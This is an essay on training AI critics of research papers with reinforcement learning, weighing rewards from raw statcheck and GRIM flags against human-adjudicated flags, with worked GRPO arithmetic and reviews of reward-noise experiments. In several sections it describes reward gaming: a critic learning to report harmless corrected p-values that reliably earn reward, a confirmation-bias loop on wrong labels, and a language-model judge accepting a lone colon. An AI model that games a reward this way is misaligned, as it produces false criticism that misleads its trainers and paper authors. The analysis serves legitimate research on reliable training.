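# Raw or human-checked flags: what to reward when training AI critics of research

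## How a mismatch in a paper becomes a reward

A research critic is an AI model trained to find and report faults in research papers. It takes the text of a paper and returns a list of reports, each naming a fault and where it occurs. The fault might be a missing control group, a conclusion broader than the sample, or a p-value that does not follow from the test printed beside it. One reason developers want such models is the volume of papers to review. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperCritic* that submissions to AI conferences are growing exponentially while the number of qualified reviewers stays limited.

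Training by trial and error needs a score for every report the critic makes. People can provide the scores, but that is slow and expensive. A program can score reports of one kind of fault, because papers contain many numbers that have to agree with one another, and software can test whether they do. A fixed program that does this is a mechanical check, and a mismatch it reports is a raw flag until a person reviews it. A trainer can reward the critic whenever it reports a flagged mismatch, but some mismatches are harmless, and the program flags them in the same way as real errors. The trainer can accept this, pay people to sort all the flags first, or have people sort only some of them. Which option is sensible depends on how often the program is wrong and whether the critic learns to repeat its errors.

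### Recomputing one p-value

One example is statcheck, a free program that extracts test results from psychology papers and recalculates their p-values. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that did not match the reported test result, and one in eight contained a mismatch that may have affected the statistical conclusion.

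A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If a paper reports the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, its p-value can be checked without the data. In a comparison of two groups, the statistic is usually t, the difference between the group means divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are the number of people minus two. These two numbers determine the two-sided p-value.

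An invented paper compares two groups of 15 people and prints "t(28) = 2.20, p = .11". The program converts the file to plain text, searches for strings in American Psychological Association format, and extracts the 28, the 2.20 and the .11. It then recomputes the p-value as the area under the t distribution with 28 degrees of freedom that lies beyond 2.20 in either direction, which is .036, and compares this with the printed .11. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the printed 2.20 could stand for anything from 2.195 to 2.205, which gives p-values between .0358 and .0366. The program therefore marks the result as inconsistent. Because the recomputed value is below the usual .05 threshold and the printed one is above it, the result also belongs to a more serious class, which Nuijten and colleagues call a gross inconsistency.

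Statcheck's allowance for rounding can determine whether it flags a result. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, a paper reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. Recalculating from 2.0 gives p = .055, so the author seems to have claimed a significance that the test does not support. But 2.0 may be a rounded 2.05, for which p is .0498, so statcheck does not flag the result. It makes a similar allowance for one-sided tests if the article contains "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" and the result would be consistent as a one-sided test. These allowances remove two sources of harmless mismatch. The designers also accepted a loss of coverage in exchange for automation. Statcheck does not check most results in tables or other formats, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

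The GRIM test, another mechanical check that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes alongside statcheck, flags means that are impossible for the sample size. If 25 people answer a question in whole numbers, their mean has to be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.44 and 3.48 are possible and 3.45 is not. Both tools check whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with each other, but not whether they match the data, so they miss a wrong number that is consistent with the others.

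### The same flag for an error and for a sound result

Two authors could print "t(28) = 2.20, p = .11" for different reasons. Suppose the first author's software returned p = .036, but she copied .11 from the line below. That is a real error, and it hides a significant result.

The second author ran three comparisons. Running more tests raises the chance that one comes out significant by luck, so he used a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Multiplying .0362 by three gave .109, which he rounded to .11, and he described the correction in his methods section. The mismatch is a benign discrepancy, meaning one with a legitimate explanation. His paper has nothing wrong with it, except perhaps that a note beside the number would have helped.

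The two papers contain the same string of characters, so statcheck produces the same flag for both. It doesn't account for corrections for multiple testing. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they encountered it eleven times when they compared statcheck's output with a manual check. GRIM has the same weakness. A mean of 3.45 is impossible for 25 answers but possible for 20, if five people skipped the question. Somebody has to read the rest of the paper to tell these cases apart. Once that person has judged the raw flag to be either a real error or a benign discrepancy, it becomes an adjudicated flag.

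### The training loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards that a program computes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of what happens when such programs err, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The program usually compares the final answer to a math problem with an answer key, or runs code against tests. For a research critic, the list of raw flags would replace the answer key.

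*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of this training into four steps: sampling, scoring, normalisation and update. For a critic, the round would begin with the model reading one paper and writing several independent responses, say eight, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Assume for simplicity that each response reports a fault in a single result. A scoring program then looks up that result in the list of flags and gives the response a reward of 1 if it is there and 0 if it is not.

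The third step puts the rewards on a relative scale. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It assigns response *i* the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of that response, G is the number of responses to the same paper, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. In the last step the algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size.

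Suppose two of the eight responses report the flagged p-value and six report something else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the two responses receives an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six receives −0.58, so the critic becomes a little more likely to report p-values of this kind. One of the six may contain an excellent point about a missing control group, but it still receives −0.58 because the mechanical check has no flag for control groups.

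When all eight responses earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the critic learns nothing from that paper. A response that never appears among the samples cannot be reinforced, so the critic must occasionally find a fault before training can make it do so more often. Rad and colleagues derive the same condition for models that solve problems, which must already produce some correct solutions for the algorithm to amplify.

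The formula doesn't account for whether a report is true. For the author who corrected his p-value, the two responses that report an error receive the same +1.73. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### An invented example: 10,000 reported results

How much harm this does depends on the checker's error rates, which are measured in several ways that can give very different impressions of the same tool. In an invented example, a mechanical checker runs over 10,000 reported results, of which 500 are wrong. It flags 400 of the wrong results and 200 of the sound ones. Those 200 sound results include all 150 corrected p-values in the collection.

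| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound results: corrected p-values | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Sound results: all others | 50 | 9,300 | 9,350 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked results that contain a real error, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 400 of 600, or 67%. Accuracy is the share of all results that the checker classifies correctly, here 400 wrong results and 9,300 sound ones, or 97%. This high accuracy means little, because a program that never flagged anything would still be right about the 95% of results that are sound.

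The true positive rate is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 200 of 9,500, or 2.1%. Youden's index (J) is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, about 0.78 in this case. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that does no better than chance has a J of 0. A negative J means that the checker flags sound items at a higher rate than wrong ones.

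Unlike J, precision depends on the base rate of errors. If the same checker, with the same two rates, checks a more careful literature in which only 100 of 10,000 results are wrong, it will flag 80 of those and about 208 sound results. J is still 0.78, but precision drops to 28%. A precision figure from one field is therefore of little use for predicting precision in another until somebody knows how common errors are there.

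In training, J is also the difference in average reward between reporting a wrong result and reporting a sound one. The critic earns an average of 0.80 for reporting a randomly chosen wrong result, because the checker has flagged 80% of them, and 0.021 for a randomly chosen sound result. This difference pushes the critic towards reporting real errors. Gupta and Joshi show that subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the reward and leaves a signal scaled by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal again.

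That reasoning holds if the checker's mistakes are random errors, meaning that nobody could predict them from the item or the response. In the invented example, suppose this is true of the 50 miscellaneous benign flags. The other 150 are plainly learnable errors, meaning that they follow a recognisable feature, so a trained model can learn to predict or trigger them. A critic earns a reward of 1 every time it reports a corrected p-value, but only four times in five when it reports a real error. Reporting corrected p-values is therefore the best way to earn reward in this collection, even though nothing is wrong with those results, and the overall J of 0.78 does not show this.

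### Three ways to reward a flag

The trainer's first option is to reward raw flags. In the example, all 600 flags count as correct answers, including the 200 benign ones, and no one has to read anything.

Full adjudication means that people judge all 600 flags and the reward goes only to reports of the 400 real errors. If they judge perfectly, precision rises from 67% to 100%, but J rises only from 0.78 to 0.80, because people who look only at flags will never see the 100 errors that the checker missed. The benefit is that the critic is no longer rewarded for reporting the 150 corrected p-values, though it isn't penalized for reporting them either. If two of eight responses report a benign discrepancy and the other six earn nothing, adjudication brings all eight to zero, and the critic learns nothing from that paper.

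The third option is for people to judge a sample of the flags, perhaps 60 of the 600, and treat the result as representative of the rest. The sample can be used to set soft labels, where the reward is not 0 or 1 but the estimated probability that a flag is a real error. If the sample is large enough to show the pattern in the example, the reward would be near 0 for corrected p-values and near 0.89 for the remaining flags, since 400 of those 450 are real. The sample can also be used for a spot-check audit, in which people review a chosen sample of flags while the rest earn their rewards automatically.

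### What reviewer models earn rewards for now

Existing models that write peer reviews mostly learn from other signals. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for predicting a rating close to the average human rating, a penalty for missing parts of the required format, and a reward that depends on whether a second model prefers the review to a reference review. The rating reward alone had led to generic reviews. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) used GRPO with a weighted sum of nine scores. Eight cover the content of a review, such as how much of it is criticism or suggestions, and the ninth measures overlap in wording with the manuscript. None of them measures whether a criticism is true. Fitting the weights to human preferences between reviews gave the overlap score 8.67 of the 9 available points.

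*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), a later system, kept the nine scores and added rewards for agreeing with machine-written descriptions of the figures and assessments of the paper's novelty. These rewards tie reviews to something outside their own style, but during training the criticism score tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessments rose. PaperCritic comes closer to rewarding true criticism because its reward depends partly on whether a model judges each point to be sound, but that judgement is not a mechanical check.

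The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists four systems under reinforcement learning, and all four take their rewards from sources of these kinds. As of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a research critic trained on the output of statcheck, GRIM or a similar tool. The "scientific critic" in *ReCrit* (2026) learns to reconsider answers to closed-form science questions and does not look for faults in papers, so it is not an exception.

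The evidence on training with a faulty checker therefore has to come from other tasks. Gupta and Joshi cover 58 studies, and those that report training outcomes deal mostly with mathematics and code. Applying their results to research critics is an inference, and sometimes a weak one. In the measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, rule-based checkers of mathematics answers have a precision of at least 0.99 and fail mainly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected notation. A check that flags corrected p-values makes the opposite error, because it accepts wrong answers. Tests for code are a closer comparison, since they tend to accept wrong programs. But a research critic also chooses which of a paper's results to report, unlike a model that is given a mathematics problem to solve, so training can shift its choices towards the results that the checker gets wrong.

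## The case for rewarding raw flags

The most obvious argument for rewarding raw flags is price. Once somebody has written a mechanical check, running it on one more paper costs almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi count cheap rewards that need no human annotation among the main attractions of RLVR. The low price matters because a single training run uses a great many rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code by sampling 16 responses to each of 48 problems at every step. Their shorter runs lasted 261 steps, so the checker scored about 200,000 responses per run.

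A research critic would need fewer human judgements than that, because one judgement of a flag sets the reward for every later response that reports it. The number of judgements still grows with the literature. If a checker flagged 6% of results, as in the invented example, people would have to judge 15,000 flags in a collection the size of Nuijten and colleagues' 250,000 p-values. If searching a methods section for a correction takes ten minutes, which is a guess, that is 2,500 hours of work. The program also covers fields, decades and reporting styles that a hand-picked sample would leave out.

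A fixed program also returns the same verdict on the same string whoever runs it. Two readers may disagree about whether an unexplained correction counts as an error, and one reader's standard can shift over several weeks. When the trainer finds a fault in the program's rule, they can fix it and rerun the check on the whole collection. A critic's wording also can't sway a lookup in a list of flags, whereas Gupta and Joshi cite work in which a language model acting as judge approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

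The case for raw flags would fail if wrong rewards taught the critic the wrong lesson. The theoretical defence is that random errors in the rewards slow learning but don't reverse it.

### From a noisy reward to the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues derive this result for GRPO. In the simplest version there is one prompt and the model can give two kinds of response, good and bad. For a critic, a good response reports a real error and a bad one reports a sound result. Let p be the probability that the critic writes a bad response. The checker rewards good responses at its true positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at its false positive rate (FPR), so the average reward is

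q = TPR · (1 − p) + FPR · p = TPR − J · p

where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

In a large group, the mean and standard deviation in the GRPO formula are close to q and σ. The average advantage of a good response is then (TPR − q)/σ, which equals J·p/σ, and that of a bad response is (FPR − q)/σ, which equals −J·(1 − p)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

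advantage gap = J / σ

Suppose the 10,000 results of the invented example form one long paper from which an untrained critic picks results at random, and assume for now that all 200 benign flags are random errors. Then p is 0.95, the average reward is 0.06 and σ is 0.24. Reports of real errors have an average advantage of +3.12 and reports of sound results −0.16, a gap of 3.28. A perfect checker would give a gap of 4.59, so the raw flags keep about 71% of the signal even though one flag in three is benign.

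The remaining step is to turn the gap into a change in p. The update acts on the log-odds of a bad response, ln(p/(1 − p)), and lowers them in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p). The result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. As long as the critic produces some responses of both kinds, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether p falls or rises.

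If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the critic ends up reporting only real errors. If J is zero, both kinds of response earn the same average reward, so p changes only by chance. If J is negative, p climbs towards one and the critic loses whatever ability it started with. As long as J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change its outcome, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point as training with a perfect one.

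The factor p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625 when half of the responses are bad but only 0.0023 when 95% are, so a critic that seldom finds a real error will improve slowly at first, even with a perfect checker.

An advocate of raw flags can therefore answer someone who inspects the flags and finds most of them benign. Most flags were benign in the more careful literature of the earlier example, but J was still 0.78, so a critic would learn to report real errors there too if the mistakes in the flags were random. This argument doesn't cover mistakes that a critic can learn, such as the flags on corrected p-values.

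### Flipping rewards at random in code training

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to solve Python problems. They determined whether each program was correct with unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected output. They then flipped verdicts at random, with separate probabilities for correct and incorrect programs. They trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and five runs per setting, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems without flipping any verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those 594 problems on the first attempt.

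| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The false negative rate is the share of correct programs that the checker rejects, or one minus the true positive rate. As the theory predicts, the boundary between improvement and decline was at J = 0. The model improved under every checker with a positive J, barely changed at zero and lost almost all its ability at −0.1. That collapse is larger than such a small negative J would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a deteriorating model writes responses that exceed the length limit. The training software gives those responses a reward of zero, which can push the real J lower still.

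The table is weaker evidence for the claim that noise does not change the endpoint. No noisy run reached 20.8%. Accuracy was rising in all runs with a positive J, which is consistent with a delay, but 1,410 steps are too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

In the two rows at J = 0.3, the checker that accepted 70% of wrong programs did 1.4 points more damage than the one that rejected 70% of correct programs. The formula for the gap may explain why. Two such checkers have equal gaps when half of the responses are bad. When more than half are bad, rewards vary less under the checker whose only errors are rejecting correct programs, so σ is smaller and the gap is larger. If every problem were as hard as the average one, 87.2% of the model's first responses would be bad, and the gaps would be 1.56 with false negatives only and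 0.68 with false positives only. In groups of eight the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because a checker that rejects most correct programs often leaves a group with no reward.

False negatives do more harm than false positives when most responses are good, and the reverse holds when most are bad. An untrained critic will probably flag many more sound results than wrong ones, so those mistaken flags are likely to harm its early training more than missed errors do. A mechanical check has the advantage that its false positive rate should be far below 70%, and the invented checker's is 2.1%.

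### Flipping whole groups and single responses

Plesner and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short exercises from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP) and evaluated it on 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of them that a program passes. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they made one random draw with a fixed probability of inverting every test result for all 16 responses. The scores below are averages over two fixed evaluations late in training, with three to six runs per setting.

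| Groups flipped | Mean score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average score stayed within one point of clean training at every rate tested, and at 30% it fell by about two points. Even with 40% flipped, the trained model kept most of its gain over the untrained model, which scored 0.487. But the intervals allow a loss of about three points at 20% and four at 5%, and they cover only variation between runs on the same 90 problems.

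This kind of noise does so little harm because inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. In the earlier group of eight, the two responses at +1.73 would drop to −1.73 and the other six would rise from −0.58 to +0.58. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage of the first two is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, or 1.04, which is 60% of the clean value. J is also 0.6 for a checker with 20% errors in each direction. On average, the responses keep their order within the group as long as the inversion rate is below 50%.

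Some of the improvement under noisy rewards may have come from learning to finish and format an answer, and Plesner and colleagues couldn't separate that part from better programming. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer. Responses without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of −0.25, and the experimenters did not flip this penalty.

Flipping single responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the best score of Qwen3 8B fell from 0.900 with clean training to 0.891 when whole groups were flipped, 0.864 when each response was flipped independently, and 0.854 when each test result was flipped independently. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with response-level noise than with group-level noise. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. A single flip changes the ranking inside a group. If the checker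 wrongly rewards a third response in the group of eight, that response receives the same +1.29 as the two right ones.

A research critic would probably face something closer to this second pattern, because eight responses to one paper can report eight different results, and the mechanical check may be wrong about only one of them. But mechanical checks also repeat their errors, which neither experiment tested. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, so a problem that received inverted rewards once would usually receive correct ones the next time. Statcheck wrongly flags the same corrected p-value on every pass. Such errors can still cancel out across papers if they have no common feature, but they won't cancel out within one paper.

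### Two models as checkers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. Trained with the larger checker, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871. With the smaller checker, Qwen3 4B, its score peaked early, at 0.704 on step 39, and fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the checker's rewards kept rising.

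Both checkers accepted more than 90% of the correct outputs they saw, but the smaller one had lower precision. The current revision of the paper does not conclude from this that precision matters more than recall, the share of correct outputs that a checker accepts. Each checker judged the outputs of the model it was training, and precision falls when a model produces fewer correct programs, so the smaller checker's low precision could be partly a result of the poor training. There was also only one run per checker.

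A further experiment varied false positives and false negatives separately, but it can't settle the matter either. For each kind of error, it used one random draw for the whole group of responses to a problem. If only one kind occurs, all responses in the group get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Swapping the two error rates therefore doesn't change the distribution of advantages, apart from negligible effects of the formatting penalty.

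Gupta and Joshi cite older figures from Plesner and colleagues' paper and list it as advising practitioners to put precision first. In the revised version, Plesner and colleagues make no general recommendation about precision versus recall, and they say that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. The results support the narrower claim that a model can learn a good deal from an imperfect checker in the settings they tried. They also tried one task outside programming, graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B started at 0.540 and reached 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped, in one run each.

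### Differences between model families

An earlier experiment, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, looks even more favourable to noisy rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, while clean rewards raised it to 75.85%. When the rewards were inverted for 50% of the questions, the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts when J is zero. The experiment used an older algorithm, PPO, so the tolerance for noise is not specific to GRPO.

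One result from the same experiment counts against the theory. When Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, collapsed. J is 0.4 at that rate, so under the theory the noise should only have slowed learning. In the coding experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the same model's best scores under whole-group noise were between 0.643 and 0.678, close to its clean score of 0.658, so it does not collapse under all reward noise. The cause of the collapse is unknown because there was only one run at each noise level.

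Results from Qwen models need particular caution. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. If a model can improve that much from random rewards, its improvement under noisy rewards is weak evidence of how much noise other models can tolerate. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

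Random errors should also reduce accuracy somewhat when the training budget is limited or when the trainer uses a KL penalty, a common term that penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that under such a penalty p no longer falls to zero. It settles where the pull of the reward, which is proportional to J/σ, balances the pull back towards the starting model. A noisier checker pulls less strongly, so training ends closer to where it began, and more steps do not help. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both set the penalty to zero in their GRPO experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues kept it and trained for a fixed number of passes. Gupta and Joshi report that in those results random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from training without clipping,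 which limits how far one update can move the model.

### Whether more computing makes up for noise

If noise only slows learning, a trainer could make up for the errors in cheap, unchecked flags by using more computing. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics problems in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026 workshop). They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, under every combination of false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points. They also tried 8, 16 and 32 responses per problem.

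More responses per problem improved accuracy but did not close the gap to clean training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a formula to the larger model's final accuracy. With both error rates at 40%, it predicts a loss of about 18 points, of which going from 8 to 32 responses per problem recovers about 7. The fit is rough, however, and the formula also predicts that a checker with 30% false positives trains a better model than a perfect checker. The researchers advise caution about that result because they ran each setting only once.

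This is a practical problem for the "rate, not fate" claim, but it doesn't quite refute it. The theory concerns the number of training steps, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of responses and kept to one pass through the data. They chose one pass because training rewards levelled off well before it ended. They also used a small KL penalty, and the theory predicts that noisy training with such a penalty will level off at a lower accuracy.

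Their other main conclusion, that false negatives do more harm than false positives, appears to contradict Rad and colleagues. The fitted formulas give this conclusion only mixed support. For the larger model, accuracy with 50% false negatives alone is about 2 points lower than with 50% false positives alone, but for the smaller model it is about 4 points higher. With clean rewards and 8 responses, the formulas give a final accuracy of about 61% for the larger model and 40% for the smaller. This pattern matches the gap formula, which predicts that false positives do more harm when most responses are wrong and false negatives do more harm when most are right. The confirmation is weak because each setting was run only once.

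In additional runs with equal rates of both errors, Mitsuhashi and colleagues used up to 64 responses per problem. The larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 responses than with a perfect checker and 4 responses. Sixteen times as many responses is a lot of extra computing for a trainer who could have removed the errors. But scoring a research critic's extra responses would only require looking each one up in a list of flags, and the trainer can weigh the added computing against the 2,500 hours of reading.

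## The case for having people judge every flag

Those 2,500 hours of reading are worth paying for if raw flags teach a critic the wrong thing. One reason to expect this is that a flag only records a mismatch, so a critic that learns to report flags can at best equal an existing program. Another is that a benign flag earns the same undeserved reward on every pass through the data, and in some experiments labels with this kind of repeated, non-random error did lasting damage.

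### A perfect copy of the checker

If training succeeds completely, the critic will report exactly those results that earn a reward. If raw flags were rewarded in the invented example, it would report all 600 flagged results, with the checker's precision of 67%. Anyone could get the same list by running the checker, at almost no cost and without the risk that a language model gets the arithmetic wrong.

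If people judge every flag, a critic that fitted its rewards perfectly would report the 400 real errors and omit the 200 benign discrepancies. To tell them apart, it would have to find the sentence in the methods section that explains a corrected p-value, which statcheck cannot do. It would learn this mainly from papers that contain both kinds of flag, because a report of the benign discrepancy then scores lower than a report of the real error in the same group.

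People can also judge whether an error matters. In most of the papers where Nuijten and colleagues found a mismatch, it did not affect the statistical conclusion. Ryu and colleagues separated correctness from importance in the data for PaperCritic. They call a review point sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim of the paper may not hold. Slightly fewer than half of the sound points in their dataset were also substantive.

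PaperCritic's precision, here the share of its points that are both sound and substantive, was 47.4%. When the researchers removed the judgement of soundness from the reward and kept the rest, precision fell to 13.1%, close to the untrained model's 11.3%. Raw flags are a better reward than one with no test of soundness, since a mechanical check does test something, but the result shows how readily a critic produces false criticism when the reward doesn't penalise it.

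### Faults that the program cannot parse

An advocate of raw flags can reply that a critic trained to reproduce Statcheck's flags may end up catching errors that Statcheck misses. Statcheck skips most tables and any result in an unusual format. A critic that has learned to compare a test statistic with its p-value in running text might do the same in a table, and might even flag totals that don't add up.

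PaperCritic offers some evidence for this kind of transfer. Ryu and colleagues trained it only on submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, training raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 22.7 to 58.7. The score also rose from 7.2 to 10.5 on code review and from 13.8 to 20.1 on legal contracts. GPT-5.4 graded these tests, and its judgements had also shaped the training reward, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to how GPT-5.4 grades.

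But PaperCritic's reward covered every kind of fault that bears on a paper's soundness, while a reward from raw flags covers only one. The raw-flag reward discourages the critic from reporting a missing control group, or a real error in a table, which statcheck didn't read. The trainer could leave reports unscored when they concern things statcheck can't check, and the critic might then apply its skill to tables. But it would also report benign discrepancies there, such as corrected p-values. Adjudication gives the critic a better idea of what an error is, but it doesn't widen the critic's scope either.

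A critic can also learn to report mismatches without learning to identify them correctly. After reinforcement learning, 9.5% of PaperCritic's review points alleged inconsistent notation or equations, up from 0.3% after an earlier stage of training on reference reviews. These criticisms were sound less often than its others, by 25.1 percentage points. In one, PaperCritic proposed a correction identical to the original expression. Ryu and colleagues leave the cause open.

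### Training on labels that are really wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines the harm from persistent errors. Shao and colleagues (2025) had trained a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5 points of that of a model trained on clean data, which suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers had not recognised the same answer in another notation.

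Zhu and Kang then re-verified the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, and a rule-based program compared the supposedly wrong label with that list. GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed because of their format. They read 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample. They found no errors in the final sample of 100, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The pipeline excluded 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

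The 16.4% fits poorly with the first inspection. If it were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The pipeline may therefore have left some correct labels in the data, although the last hand check suggests otherwise. Any that remained would make the measured damage too small.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, once on the cleaned set of wrong labels and once on correct ones. Training on the wrong labels gave lower accuracy than training on the correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

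The wrong labels came from the base model's mistakes, so the model already tended to give those answers. During training it earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, while its responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". A research critic could enter a similar loop if it already tends to report every p-value that looks odd beside its test statistic, because rewards for benign flags would reinforce the habit.

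The loss of 8 to 10 points came from training on labels that were all wrong, which no trainer would knowingly do. With 10% wrong labels, the average loss was 1.5 points, and it grew with the share of wrong labels. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. But the 1.5-point loss is not clearly larger than what Plesner and colleagues measured when they flipped 10% of groups at random, and the tasks differ.

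### Correcting the algorithm instead of the labels

A training algorithm that allows for the checker's errors would cost less than having people judge every flag. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections that use the checker's error rates to adjust the rewards or the size of the updates. When random errors were added to mathematics rewards, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, both corrections brought results close to those of training without the added errors.

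Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections on data in which half the labels were wrong, and gave it the true error rate. They also tried four other variants of GRPO that change how it scales advantages, limits updates or discards groups with equal rewards. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data, and none beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark at once.

The correction fails because it works with an average. If a problem's answer key is wrong, the right answer always earns 0 and the wrong answer in the key earns 1. Multiplying all rewards by a common factor doesn't change which answer earns more. Likewise, a trainer who knows that a third of all flags are benign still doesn't know which ones. In the literature that Gupta and Joshi survey, re-verifying the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys.

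### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to adjudication, because people had made the errors and people corrected them. The task, Text2SQL, is to translate a plain-English question into a database query. The team drew 600 training items at random from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item, another checked it, and a third settled disputes. They corrected 372 of the 600 items, or 62%.

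They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones, and tested them on a benchmark whose errors another group had fixed. Models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The correction for noisy rewards again brought no consistent improvement.

This is the best available evidence that paying people to check labels improves a model, and it comes from more than one model family. It also shows that training can tolerate some errors, since having 62% of items faulty lowered scores by at most 12 points. Zhu and Kang note that they studied only mathematics and Text2SQL, where a program can compare an answer with a key.

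### Persistent errors that did little harm

Rad et al. and Plesner et al. found that models tolerate considerable random noise, which seems to conflict with these results. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. The noise that models tolerated came from random flips, while the wrong labels behind the results above followed the model's own mistakes. An experiment with a third kind of error suggests that persistence alone does not make errors harmful.

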